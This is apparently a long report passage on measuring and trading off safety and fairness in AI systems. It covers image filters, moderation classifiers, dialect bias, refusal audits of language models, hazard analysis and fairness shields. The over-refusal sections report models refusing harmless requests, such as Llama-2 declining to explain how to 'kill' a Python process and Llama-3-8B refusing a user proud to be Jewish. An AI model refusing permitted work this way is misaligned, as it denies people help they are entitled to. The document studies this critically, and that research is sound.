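safe rate = 1 − (harmful images / all images generated)

It should exceed a chosen minimum, both overall and for each type of harm. Fairness has four parts:

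- Diversity of representation is how evenly the images show different groups when a prompt such as "CEO" names none.
- Equal treatment means that a prompt naming no group ("people at church") yields as many safe images as one that names a group ("Asian people at church").
- Stereotype amplification is how strongly the images link a group with a demeaning or harmful stereotype.
- Counterfactual fairness means that replacing "male" with "female" in a prompt changes the rate of harmful images by no more than a set margin.

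A further requirement, "metric equity", is that whatever measure of success the developer uses, such as the share of requests that produce an image, should be about equal for users from every group.

The researchers then generated 40,904 images from 10,226 prompts, about half of which they had written to provoke harmful output. A classifier scored each image for sexual content, and the researchers calculated the effect of a filter that blocked the highest-scoring 5%. Another classifier labelled the people in the images as feminine or masculine.

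| Prompts | Feminine images blocked | Masculine images blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name no gender | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Name a gender | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Matched pairs that differ only in gender | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Hao and colleagues concluded that the filter treated women unequally in the first comparison but could count as counterfactually fair in the other two, which they describe as equal "within a 1% margin". (The matched pairs differ by 1.2 points, and the filter blocked the masculine versions twice as often. Those pairs are also the only strict counterfactual test, because the prompts in the second row need not be alike in other respects.)

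The measures can give different results because they hold different things constant. When a prompt names no gender, the gender of the person drawn depends on the image model, so the images of women and men come from different mixes of prompts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts are suggestive and 900 are ordinary, with one image for each. The filter blocks 20% of suggestive images and 2% of ordinary ones, regardless of gender. If the model draws women for 60% of the suggestive prompts and 40% of the ordinary ones, the filter blocks 4.6% of the images of women and 3.2% of the images of men. If the researchers instead write a female and a male version of all 1,000 prompts, the filter blocks 3.8% of the images of each gender.

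Something like this may have happened in the experiment, since sexually explicit prompts produced more images of women and violent prompts more images of men. But the results do not rule out other causes. The model may draw women in more revealing clothes for the same prompt, or the classifier may give higher scores to images of women than to similar images of men. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) notes that nudity detectors tend to flag images of women more often than images of men. To separate these causes, people would have to judge which blocked images were really explicit.

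Many of the blocked images probably were not explicit. The developers had removed explicit material from the model's training data, so the cut-off for the top 5% was a score of only about 0.09 out of 1. If the scores are roughly calibrated, an image just above the cut-off has about a one in ten chance of being explicit. Most of the unequal blocking would then be false positives.

However, its effect on what users see is small. Before filtering, prompts that named no gender produced masculine images more often than feminine ones, by 11.5 points. If every image showed one or the other, about 44% showed women, and the filter lowered that share by less than half a point. Most of the imbalance came from the image model. Hao and colleagues still recommend choosing filters under several constraints at once, so that they block explicit images while keeping the difference between groups small.

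### Why moderation classifiers react to the names of groups

Text filters have a longer record of unequal treatment. They are trained on comments that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Some groups are frequent targets of hate, so the filters learn to treat those groups' names as evidence of hate.

Suppose 30% of the training comments that mention group B are hateful, compared with 5% of those that mention group A. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that flags anything more likely hateful than not will flag a comment about B if its other words are more than about 2.3 times as common in hateful comments as in harmless ones. For a comment about A, they must be more than 19 times as common. The classifier will block more harmless comments about B and miss more attacks on A. But the lower threshold for B doesn't apply to attacks that use coded language and never name the group, so the same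 classifier can block too many harmless comments about B and still fail to protect B from attacks.

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. All of them missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenged hate, and content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

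Narrow training data can add to the problem, because a classifier may learn one person's habits of speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite an analysis of one hate-speech dataset, which found that a single author had written 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author had written 90% of the racist ones.

Newer filters built from language models have a related weakness. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model designed to screen text for other models. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was 90% on one dataset and zero on another. It detected openly toxic text well but was poor at detecting stereotypes about groups.

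### What a gap in flagging rates means

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared how often four commercial classifiers flagged comments that mentioned different groups. OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps overall:

| Comparison | Gap in share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Heterosexual and other sexual orientations | 13.2 points |
| Men and other genders | 7.4 points |
| White and other ethnic groups | 5.1 points |
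| Physical and other disabilities | 3.3 points |

The disability figure compares one kind of disability with others, so it cannot show whether the classifier treats disabled and non-disabled people alike. The gaps are absolute values, so they do not show which group the classifier flagged more often.

More importantly, the measure is statistical parity, which even a perfect classifier violates if comments about one group are toxic more often. Achara and Chhabra also made a comparison using only comments that were negative about the people they mentioned, but this only partly solves the problem, because a negative comment isn't necessarily toxic. False positive and miss rates for each group would be more informative, and the dataset has the toxicity labels needed to calculate them.

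The study's baseline, which flags comments at random, is almost perfectly fair by this measure. Google's classifier came closest to the baseline, but it also flagged far more comments than the other three classifiers, partly because some of its 16 categories have little to do with safety.

The gaps also depended on the classifiers' cut-off and on how the researchers grouped the comments. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 made the Perspective classifier fairer and Google's less fair. When comments mentioned both gender and ethnicity, the ethnic gap in OpenAI's classifier rose from 5.1 to 10.4 points, while the gender gap fell from 7.4 to 3.5. The OpenAI results are for an older version of its classifier.

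### Dialect

A filter can also treat people unequally because of how they write. Davidson et al. (2017) and Sap et al. (2019) found that moderation systems tended to flag African American English as offensive. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether filters for image prompts have the same problem. They took 4,616 prompts, about half of them harmful, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite them in five dialects, and checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

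The results differed by filter and by dialect:

- NSFW-T, an open-source filter from 2022, flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. For Indian English the rate hardly changed, and for Jamaican English it fell to 8.0%.
- LatentGuard flagged 37.3% of harmful prompts in standard English and 52.4% in African American English.
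- OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

The additional prompts that LatentGuard flagged were harmful, so blocking them makes the system safer, although Kim and colleagues describe this result as over-flagging. However, the share of harmless prompts that LatentGuard flagged also rose, from 3.8% to 8.1% for African American English. NSFW-T caught more harmful prompts in that dialect (88% instead of 72%) but blocked twice as many harmless ones. The tradeoff was much worse for Chicano English, where the share of harmful prompts caught rose by 4.5 percentage points and the share of harmless prompts blocked rose by 28.

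With OpenAI's service, the dialect gap is small beside the overall miss rate, which was 70% even in standard English.

The researchers added random typing errors that changed the prompts about as much as the dialects did. The filters did not respond to these errors as they had to the dialects, so unfamiliar spelling does not explain the results.

NSFW-T's dialect penalty seems to come from its training data. It disappeared when the researchers retrained the underlying model on the same number of prompts, split equally among standard English and the five dialects. Because data in some dialects are scarce, they also tried drawing balanced batches from unbalanced data, which produced most of the gain they got from a method designed to minimise worst-group error. Balancing groups did little for the chest X-ray models described earlier, but a text filter works directly on the words and spellings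 that distinguish a dialect, so it is more likely to need examples of each.

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

Language models refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with published weights, most of them small and all at least a generation old by late 2026. They measured two error rates:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

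harmful compliance rate = harmful requests answered unsafely / all harmful requests

Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also judged all the answers. The table gives results for four models on OR-Bench, a set of requests, many of which look risky but are harmless.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
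| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for judging how it handles harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B shows that a model can keep both rates low.

But the correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. In the published results for the other 20 models, the correlation is about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless requests tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. With so few models, that figure is uncertain too. Comparing models also doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious, which may still lead it to refuse more harmless requests while complying with fewer harmful ones.

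Some models refused harmless requests because of particular words in them. When asked how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program, Llama-2 replied that it could not help harm any living being. The names of groups can have a similar effect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts across all groups. Llama-3-8B, a related model, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying its reply might seem discriminatory.

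These group results come from ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 groups. Comparing raw refusal rates could mislead, because the groups have different shares of hateful statements. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculated what each group's refusal rate would be if it had the same share as the whole dataset:

adjusted rate = share harmless × refusal rate on the group's harmless prompts + share hateful × refusal rate on its hateful prompts

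Suppose a model refuses 20% of hateful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they are about. If 60% of the prompts about group A and 40% of those about group B are hateful, the raw refusal rates are 14% for A and 11% for B. Adjusted to an even mix of hateful and harmless prompts, both rates are 12.5%. The raw rate is 1.5 points above the adjusted rate for A and 1.5 points below it for B, entirely because the share of hateful prompts differs between the groups.

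(In one table the authors label a positive difference as "over-protection" of the group. By their own formula it means only that the group has more than its share of the prompts the model tends to refuse. A model's real sensitivity to a group shows in the adjusted rate.)

The real differences were at most one or two points, so the make-up of the data was a minor problem. The 16.32% figure needs no adjustment because it is based only on harmless prompts.

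### Are attacks on disabled people harder to stop?

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their evidence for this is weaker. Only Airavata showed a clear gap of this kind. It complied with 9.0% of attacks on people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any model and group, and with between 2.6% and 5.7% of attacks on other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied least often with attacks on people with mental disabilities, at 0.05%. The average rate across all models except Airavata was 0.36% for attacks on people with mental disabilities, 0.28% for attacks on people with physical disabilities and 0.47% for attacks on women.

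The rates also depend on which judge scores the answers. The two judges agreed closely about refusals, but one found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11% of hateful prompts and the other found 1.12%. Most differences between groups are smaller than this gap between the judges. The finding about disability is therefore a reason to check individual models, but it has not yet been shown to hold for models in general.

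### Whom models protect from attacks

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) studied requests that a model should always refuse. They wrote the names of 41 groups into each of 800 templates for harmful requests, such as an essay arguing that members of some group do not deserve good jobs. This gave 32,800 prompts, and those from the same template differed only in the group they targeted. They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all prominent models in 2024.

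| Attribute | Refused most often | Refused least often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

Refusal rates for Muslims were also high in every model. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where its refusal rates did not differ significantly. When the researchers combined two attributes, the refusal rate was usually close to that of the more protected one. For example, adding "transgender" to a nationality with few refusals often raised the rate considerably.

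Refusing these requests protects the group being attacked, so the models protected historically marginalised groups best. That might be reasonable if attacks on those groups do more harm. But Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure severity, and greater harm to other groups could hardly justify writing the essay about Canadians. The remedy is to refuse more of the attacks on less protected groups, since refusing fewer attacks on Mexicans would make treatment more equal only by protecting Mexicans less.

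Together, these two studies suggest that naming a group can lower a model's threshold for refusal. Jewish people were among the best protected from attacks, and a smaller Llama model refused harmless prompts about them unusually often. Whether they benefit overall depends on whether a published attack does more harm than being unable to discuss their own lives with a chatbot, and neither study compares these harms.

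### Refusals that depend on the user

A model may also treat users differently depending on who they seem to be. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography but gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

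Haq and Saldías tested two models. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. They also report that dialect lowered refusals almost to zero, and they interpret this as a way past the model's safety training.

Their counts support a different reading. Nearly all the refusals (1,705 of 1,743) were "soft", meaning that Gemma avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. These soft refusals were distributed as follows:

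| Prompt | Soft refusals |
| --- | --- |
| Standard English, "I'm Black" | 630 |
| African American English, no biography | 116 |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 |

Without a biography, African American English produced slightly more refusals than standard English, and only Singlish produced fewer. Removing the biography accounted for most of the drop from 630. Many of these responses may have had nothing to do with safety, since a request for the full prompt may just mean that the model did not recognise an unfinished sentence as the task. Only 38 responses were outright refusals, and users who claimed to be white received the most, at 15. The race gap is still a difference in service, because the tasks were identical and only one word of the biography changed.

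Few studies have tested newer models. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English prompts about people but none of the same prompts in Swahili. The model refused 17.8% of the English prompts that mentioned a "Black person". A Gemini model refused none in either language, so the prompts did not require refusals.

*VISTA* (2026) compared how often six models that read images refused questions about the people shown. Two older models had clear gaps between groups. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of questions about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of questions about Asian people and 49% of those about Middle Eastern people. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time, so any gap between groups was tiny.

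The most recent evidence comes from *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which gave models prompts on political topics such as abortion and Gaza, along with an invented biography of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the prompts on the first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4% and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. The older Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7%, and its refusal rates varied by 17 points with the user's stated race and by 13 with their ideology. Age, gender and education made much less difference to the Llama models. Some systems of late 2026 still refuse often, but overall rates cannot show whether they refuse some groups of users more than others.

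### Do safety and fairness scores move together?

Many organisations adapt a published model by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety and fairness rise and fall together when a model is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations and evaluated 235 of the resulting versions.

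Their safety score is the share of safe responses to 330 harmful prompts. Their fairness test has 15,876 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, in two forms. In one ambiguous question, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the model must say who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown". In the clear version, the text says that the boy is struggling. The bias score for the clear questions is

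bias = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1

A score of 0 means no bias. If 60 of 100 such answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.2. For ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply this score by the share of wrong answers, so 0.2 would become 0.05 for a model that correctly answers "unknown" three times in four.

The four original models already show that the two qualities can come apart.

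| Model | Safe responses | Correct on ambiguous questions | Bias on ambiguous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.9% | 57% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.1% | 28% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 95% | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | 66% | 0.11 |

The two safest models were the two most biased when the text did not settle the answer.

Versions that became safer after fine-tuning also tended to become more helpful, more accurate on both clear and ambiguous questions, and less biased on the clear ones. Changes in bias on ambiguous questions had no significant link to changes in safety, and Taraghi and colleagues recommend monitoring that bias separately.

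The safety and fairness scores may fall together partly because some fine-tuning damages a model's general ability. This damage will probably make the model worse at following instructions, reading questions and recognising harmful requests, so both scores would fall even if safety and fairness had no special connection.

The pattern also varied with the model and the method. In Mistral, safety and fairness improved or declined together. In Gemma, bias tended to rise as the model became safer and more helpful, especially on ambiguous questions. Methods that train a small set of additional weights generally preserved both qualities better than methods that add learned material to the prompt. With the added weights, however, the link between safety and helpfulness was weaker and sometimes negative. When the researchers fine-tuned another 96 versions on programming tasks, safety and accuracy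 on ambiguous questions both declined on average.

Neither score measures the problems described in the rest of this section. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score, and the questions about stereotypes do not test whose requests a model refuses. A developer could improve both scores while the model kept refusing harmless prompts about Jewish people.

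## Which design methods separate the two requirements, and which combine them?

A developer who has measured the safety and fairness of several candidate systems still needs a rule for choosing one. Some rules keep the two measurements separate, while others combine them into a single score. The choice between separating and combining safety and fairness also arises earlier, when engineers look for hazards in a design, and later, when a monitor corrects a system in use.

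### Four rules for choosing a system

Four rules are common:

- Separate pass marks set one limit on harm and another on the gap between groups, and a system must meet both.
- A constraint picks the least harmful system among those whose gap stays within a limit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used this rule for pretrial detention, with a limit of zero.
- A weighted sum adds the harm to the gap multiplied by some weight, and picks the lowest total. AdaFair chose its final model this way.
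- A priority order picks the best system on one requirement and uses the other only to break ties.

The four systems from the first section show how much the rule matters. Out of 1,000 people at risk, X misses 38 with a gap of 18 percentage points between groups, Z misses 23 with a gap of 3, Y misses 40 with no gap, and W misses 200 with no gap. Each column assumes the developer has built a different set of these systems.

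| Rule | All four available | X, Y and W | X and W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass marks: at most 30 missed and a gap of at most 5 points | Z | none | none |
| Constraint: fewest missed, with a gap of at most 5 points | Z | Y | W |
| Weighted sum: one point of gap counts as one missed person | Z | Y | X |
| Priority order: safety, then fairness | Z | X | X |
| Priority order: fairness, then safety | Y | Y | W |

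No two rows are the same. Most rules select Z when it is available. When it is unavailable, for example because nobody can collect the data it needs on group B, the rules select different options.

One weakness of the constraint is that it permits levelling down, so it accepts W when the only alternative is X, as the last column shows. Adding a ceiling on harm prevents this. Pass marks include such a ceiling, so they reject both, and the developer has to keep working. The delay is a drawback if the existing practice is worse than X.

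With a weighted sum, the ranking depends on the weight. Y beats X if each point of gap counts as more than 0.11 missed people, and beats Z if it counts as more than 5.7. Above 9, even W beats X. The units also matter. If the same systems served 10,000 people at risk, X would score 380 + 18 = 398 and Y would score 400, so a weight of one would now favour X. Using the share of people missed instead of the number avoids this.

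A weighted sum can also fail to select a compromise. Suppose Z is unavailable and another system, V, misses 39 people with a gap of 10 points. X beats V at any weight below 0.125 and Y beats V at any weight above 0.1, so no weight selects V, but a constraint that limits the gap to 10 points does.

Under a strict priority order, the second requirement matters only when systems tie exactly on the first, which is rare. If safety comes first, a developer must choose X over Y because X misses two fewer people, however much fairer Y is. A developer can soften the rule by treating nearly equal systems as tied. If a difference of up to five missed people counts as a tie, X and Y are treated as equally safe, and the developer chooses Y because it is fairer. Dai and Xiao point to algorithms that, for some simple types of model, can list many nearly equivalent models within minutes, which would let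 a developer pick the fairest without retraining.

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, warn against settling such conflicts haphazardly by letting one principle dominate. They catalogue ten interactions among accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. In some, improving one property also improves another. For example, making a text classifier robust to swaps of words that refer to a protected group can also make it fairer. Other interactions have both good and bad effects. Publishing how a system works helps users judge its fairness, but it also helps people exploit it. The researchers are too pessimistic about accuracy, however. They report that fairness provisions never improve it, but Dai and Xiao cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a fairness constraint did.

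Before choosing a rule, a developer can check whether the two aims conflict. By Dai and Xiao's definition, they do if setting a limit on one worsens the best achievable result on the other. With all four systems available, a gap limit of 3 points or more does not increase the number of people missed, because Z meets it. A limit of 2 points raises that number from 23 to 40.

### What practitioners made of hazard analysis

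Safety engineers do not wait for finished systems to compare. They go through a design looking for ways in which it could do harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 practitioners at six companies, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, whether two established procedures could help them:

- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the functions of a system and the ways in which each could fail. Analysts score every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it, and then multiply the scores. Scores of 8, 3 and 5 give 120, and the failures with the highest products come first.
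- System theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method of the *STPA Handbook*, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask when a control action would be unsafe, including when it comes too late or not at all.

(The paper describes FMEA's detection score the other way round, so that failures that are easier to detect would get a higher risk. The usual practice is the one given here.)

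The practitioners liked the structure of both procedures and could easily name failures, such as a chatbot that responds less favourably to postcodes in poorer areas. They found other steps harder, because a large model does not divide neatly into functions and a general-purpose model has no single setting in which to imagine its effects. Neither procedure can be used to decide whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Such an analysis could make the software only marginally safer, and would not answer the objection to automating the task at all.

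Much of the difficulty was organisational. One product manager could not say whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative. A programme manager described teams that struggled to decide what was "fair enough" and worried about liability if they were wrong. Product teams earned credit for launches, which risk assessments could delay.

These were first impressions, since the interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each procedure, using a car tyre or a surgical technique as the example, and about ten discussing it. Martelaro and colleagues were less hopeful in an earlier study of eight practitioners, which the paper cites. They concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

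### Fairness Hazard Analysis

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, from August 2026, adapts a simpler procedure that engineers use before a design is detailed. It has four steps:

1. Model the process. The analysts draw a diagram of the activities, the decisions, the people and software involved, and the information that passes between them.
2. Identify hazards. They go through each step and ask how it could lead to unfair treatment, drawing on research, company policy and the knowledge of people who do the work.
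3. Assess the hazards. For each one, they record the likely consequences and the next decision that it would affect, and rate its impact and likelihood.
4. Define controls. They change the process to prevent, detect or compensate for each hazard.

Impact runs from low through moderate and high to critical. Likelihood runs from rare through possible and likely to systemic, which means built into the process. The two ratings combine as follows:

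| Risk | Hazards at this level |
| --- | --- |
| Critical | Systemic hazards whose impact is at least high |
| High | Systemic hazards of moderate impact, likely ones of high impact, and possible or likely ones of critical impact |
| Medium-high | Likely hazards of moderate impact and possible ones of high impact |
| Medium | Likely or systemic hazards of low impact, possible ones of moderate impact, and rare ones whose impact is at least high |
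| Low | All the rest |

For example, a manager grows tired while reading a pile of CVs. The hazard is that a candidate's place in the pile affects the manager's verdict, and therefore who gets an interview. If the analysts rate the impact as moderate and the likelihood as "likely", the risk is medium-high. The proposed controls are to shuffle the pile, spread the reading over several sessions and compare the verdicts on similar candidates.

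The table gives the same "medium" rating to some very different hazards, such as a minor unfairness built into the process and a rare unfairness that could break the law.

The researchers tried the method on recruitment at two organisations. Organisation A makes industrial machinery and has about 2,000 staff, while Organisation B is a university school with about 150. Managers described each process and corrected the researchers' account of it. Two analysts then separately marked hazards on printed diagrams before comparing notes.

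The analysis found 15 hazards at A and 14 at B, affecting about 27% and 17% of the elements in each process. These percentages are a poor guide to which organisation is fairer, because about 12 elements are affected in each, and the percentages differ only because A's diagram has 45 activities and decision points while B's has 70.

Only four of the 29 hazards involved AI. One was that candidates might find the interview questions familiar if they had prepared with the same language model the school used to write them. Most of the other hazards could arise without any software. They included job descriptions tailored to a favoured candidate, unstructured interviews and committees dominated by senior members.

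The two analysts independently found the same hazard in only 13 of the 29 cases, so one analyst working alone would have missed several. The total number of hazards can be estimated from this kind of overlap, as ecologists do with animal populations. At A, one analyst found 9 hazards and the other 13, with 7 in common, which suggests a total of about 9 × 13 / 7, or 17. The true number is probably higher, because both analysts are most likely to notice the obvious hazards. At B, the managers named a concern that the analysis had missed, about informal personnel cases that never enter the official process.

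The managers also corrected the analysts. At B, they rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing the process, because one of them already supervised professorial appointments and could withhold approval. At A, the manager agreed that a CV's layout could sway a reviewer but refused to require a standard application form because it would clash with the company's personal style of recruitment.

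The trial shows that the method is usable and prompts managers to think. The researchers did not put any of the controls into practice, so it is unknown whether the method makes recruitment fairer. They consulted three managers and no candidates. They also proposed a control for every hazard regardless of its rating, so the trial did not test whether the ratings help an organisation set priorities.

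### What does not carry over from safety

Fairness Hazard Analysis lets analysts rate a hazard's impact as "none", a rating that safety engineers rarely need. Analysts use it when a difference in treatment is intentional and justified, and they record the difference without adding a control. The manager at Organisation A argued, for example, that an introvert is not qualified for a job that requires an extrovert, but someone has to decide whether the job really does require one.

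Safety engineers also make value judgements when they decide how much risk to tolerate, but they can usually agree that an injury such as a broken leg is a harm before they debate what rate of injury is acceptable. With fairness, the disagreement starts with whether there is a harm at all. In an earlier trial of the method, one participant suggested that a preference for graduates of high-ranking universities might be intentional. An organisation could record that preference as justified and consider it no further, even if it excluded most applicants from poor families. The method makes such judgements visible but doesn't ensure that they are correct, and the organisation that benefits from the practice helps to make them.

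Hazards also differ in when they become apparent. A collision happens at a particular moment, but unequal rejection rates appear only over many decisions. This difference affects the design of tools that enforce safety and fairness while a system is running.

### Shields against unsafe actions

A shield is a monitor that checks each action or decision of a system and can override it. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), develops shields for safety and for fairness.

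To build a safety shield for a car, an engineer models traffic as a game between the car and everyone else on the road. Software works backwards from collisions to find every state from which the other players could force a collision. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to such a state. If the sensor data is out of date, the shield has to allow for every position a pedestrian could have reached in the meantime.

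That caution reduces performance. In one test, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it. With one type of shield and up-to-date information, the robot collected about 50 treasures in 2,000 steps and the shield intervened 117 times. When the information was three steps old, the robot collected 30 and the shield intervened 182 times. In a realistic driving simulator, similar shields prevented collisions with cars and pedestrians even though the driving software had been made more reckless.

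The shield's guarantee holds only if its model covers everything that other people might do. The shield in the simulator was designed for pedestrians who move at most one metre in half a second, or about 7 km/h, and a child running into the road can easily exceed that. A shield also cannot brake for a child whom the car's detector has missed, so if the detector misses some groups of people more often than others, the shield does not correct the disparity.

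A probabilistic shield intervenes only when the estimated chance of avoiding a collision falls below a threshold. It avoids braking for very unlikely events but accepts some risk. Cano Córdoba's version for automated parking gives adults, older people and children different walking speeds. If the speeds are wrong for one group, its members face more risk than the threshold implies.

### Shields against biased decisions

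*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines the equivalent task for fairness as keeping a fairness measure inside a target interval while intervening as little as possible. In *Fairness Shields* (2024), Cano, Henzinger and colleagues built shields that do this for a fixed number of decisions, such as a year's hiring. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of changing it, then makes the final decision.

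The shield's software works backwards from the last decision. A history that ends within the bias limit has a future cost of zero, and one that ends outside it has an infinite cost. For every earlier history, the expected future cost is

v(history) = average over possible next applicants of min[ v(after keeping the recommendation), v(after changing it) + cost of the change ]

The bias depends only on how many people from each group have applied and been accepted, so the software needs one value for each set of counts rather than one for each possible sequence. The calculation took about a second for 100 decisions.

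Suppose the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 20 percentage points after ten applicants. Three of five applicants from group A and one of four from group B have been accepted, and the last applicant is from B. Rejecting this person would leave B at 20% and A at 60%, so the shield accepts them whatever the classifier recommends. If none of the first four applicants from B had been accepted, neither decision could have met the limit, so the shield would have intervened earlier, just as a car has to brake before a crash becomes unavoidable.

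The shield can also level down, lowering one group's acceptance rate without helping the other. If A had three of four applicants accepted and B had two of five, and the last applicant were from A, the shield would reject that person to keep A's rate at 60%.

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and the census data on high earners. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the bias limit in 44% of cases for statistical parity and 65% for equal true positive rates. With a shield, they never did. At a limit of 10 points, the average loss of accuracy was under 9% for statistical parity. For equal true positive rates it ranged from under 2% to about 60%, with the worst results on a small set of German credit records. (If that means 60 percentage points, the shielded system did worse than a coin toss.)

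The guarantee is weaker when the limit has to hold repeatedly. Suppose one applicant from A and 49 from B apply in the first period and all are rejected, then 49 from A and one from B apply in the second and all are accepted. Neither period has a gap in acceptance rates, but over both periods the rates are 98% for A and 2% for B. A shield that recalculates after each period using past decisions met the limit in every test run. The conditions for its guarantee held in all the runs for statistical parity, but in only half of those for equal true positive rates.

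These shields also switch abruptly from doing nothing to determining the decision when the limit is at risk. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes shields that reverse decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record becomes more unequal. With one of the paper's settings and a target of 50%, the shield reverses 4% of the decisions that would worsen the imbalance when one side's share is 60%, and 16% when it is 70%.

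With the shield, the long-run average provably settles at a chosen target, and with high probability it stays within a wider interval in the meantime. If an advertising platform would otherwise choose one company's advertisement 65% of the time and the target is 50%, the shield eventually reverses about 15 decisions in 100. The general bound on early violations is loose. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points on either side, the bound falls below 1% only after about 17,000 decisions, so the software calculates the risk exactly for earlier decisions.

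| Shield | Guarantee | Condition | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict safety shield | No unsafe state at any time | The model covers everything others may do | Caution about unlikely events |
| Probabilistic safety shield | Intervention when the estimated risk is too high | The modelled probabilities are right | Some accepted risk |
| Fixed-horizon fairness shield | Bias within the limit at the end, in every run | The shield can count the outcomes it needs | Overridden decisions, some of them correct |
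| Energy shield | Bias probably within limits early on, and on target in the long run | The classifier's decision rates stay constant | Random reversals |

A fixed-horizon fairness shield stays within its fairness limit even if the developer misjudges who will apply, though it then makes more disruptive changes to decisions than necessary. A strict safety shield's guarantee can fail if its model is wrong. However, a fairness shield for true positive rates needs data on each person's true outcome after the decision, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

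### Separate measures, joint design

The case for separating the two requirements is clearest in measurement. With the weighted sum above, Y scores 40, but so would a system that missed 22 people and had a gap of 18 points. The two systems need different repairs, which can't be seen from the total. With separate scores, such as those Hao and colleagues proposed for image generators, each requirement can also have an owner with the authority to stop a release. Rismani and colleagues' interviews suggest that this authority is often missing, since the team that assesses a component may be unable to act on its findings.

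The case for combining the two requirements is strongest in design, because a control that enforces one can violate the other. Suppose a hospital adds a safety shield and a fairness shield to a system that decides which patients to admit. The fairness guarantee depends on the fairness shield being able to change any decision. If the safety shield prevents it from sending a very ill patient home, the bias may exceed its limit and break the guarantee. An engineer who designs the shields together could exclude unsafe changes from the fairness calculation. The fairness shield would then correct the bias earlier, using less urgent cases, or the engineer would learn before release that no solution meets both requirements.

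Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep requirements that contradict each other, for three reasons. Different measures represent different people's values, so dropping one leaves some people's values out. Each measure captures only part of an idea such as fairness. Training on several conflicting aims can also stop a model from exploiting the quirks of a single measure.

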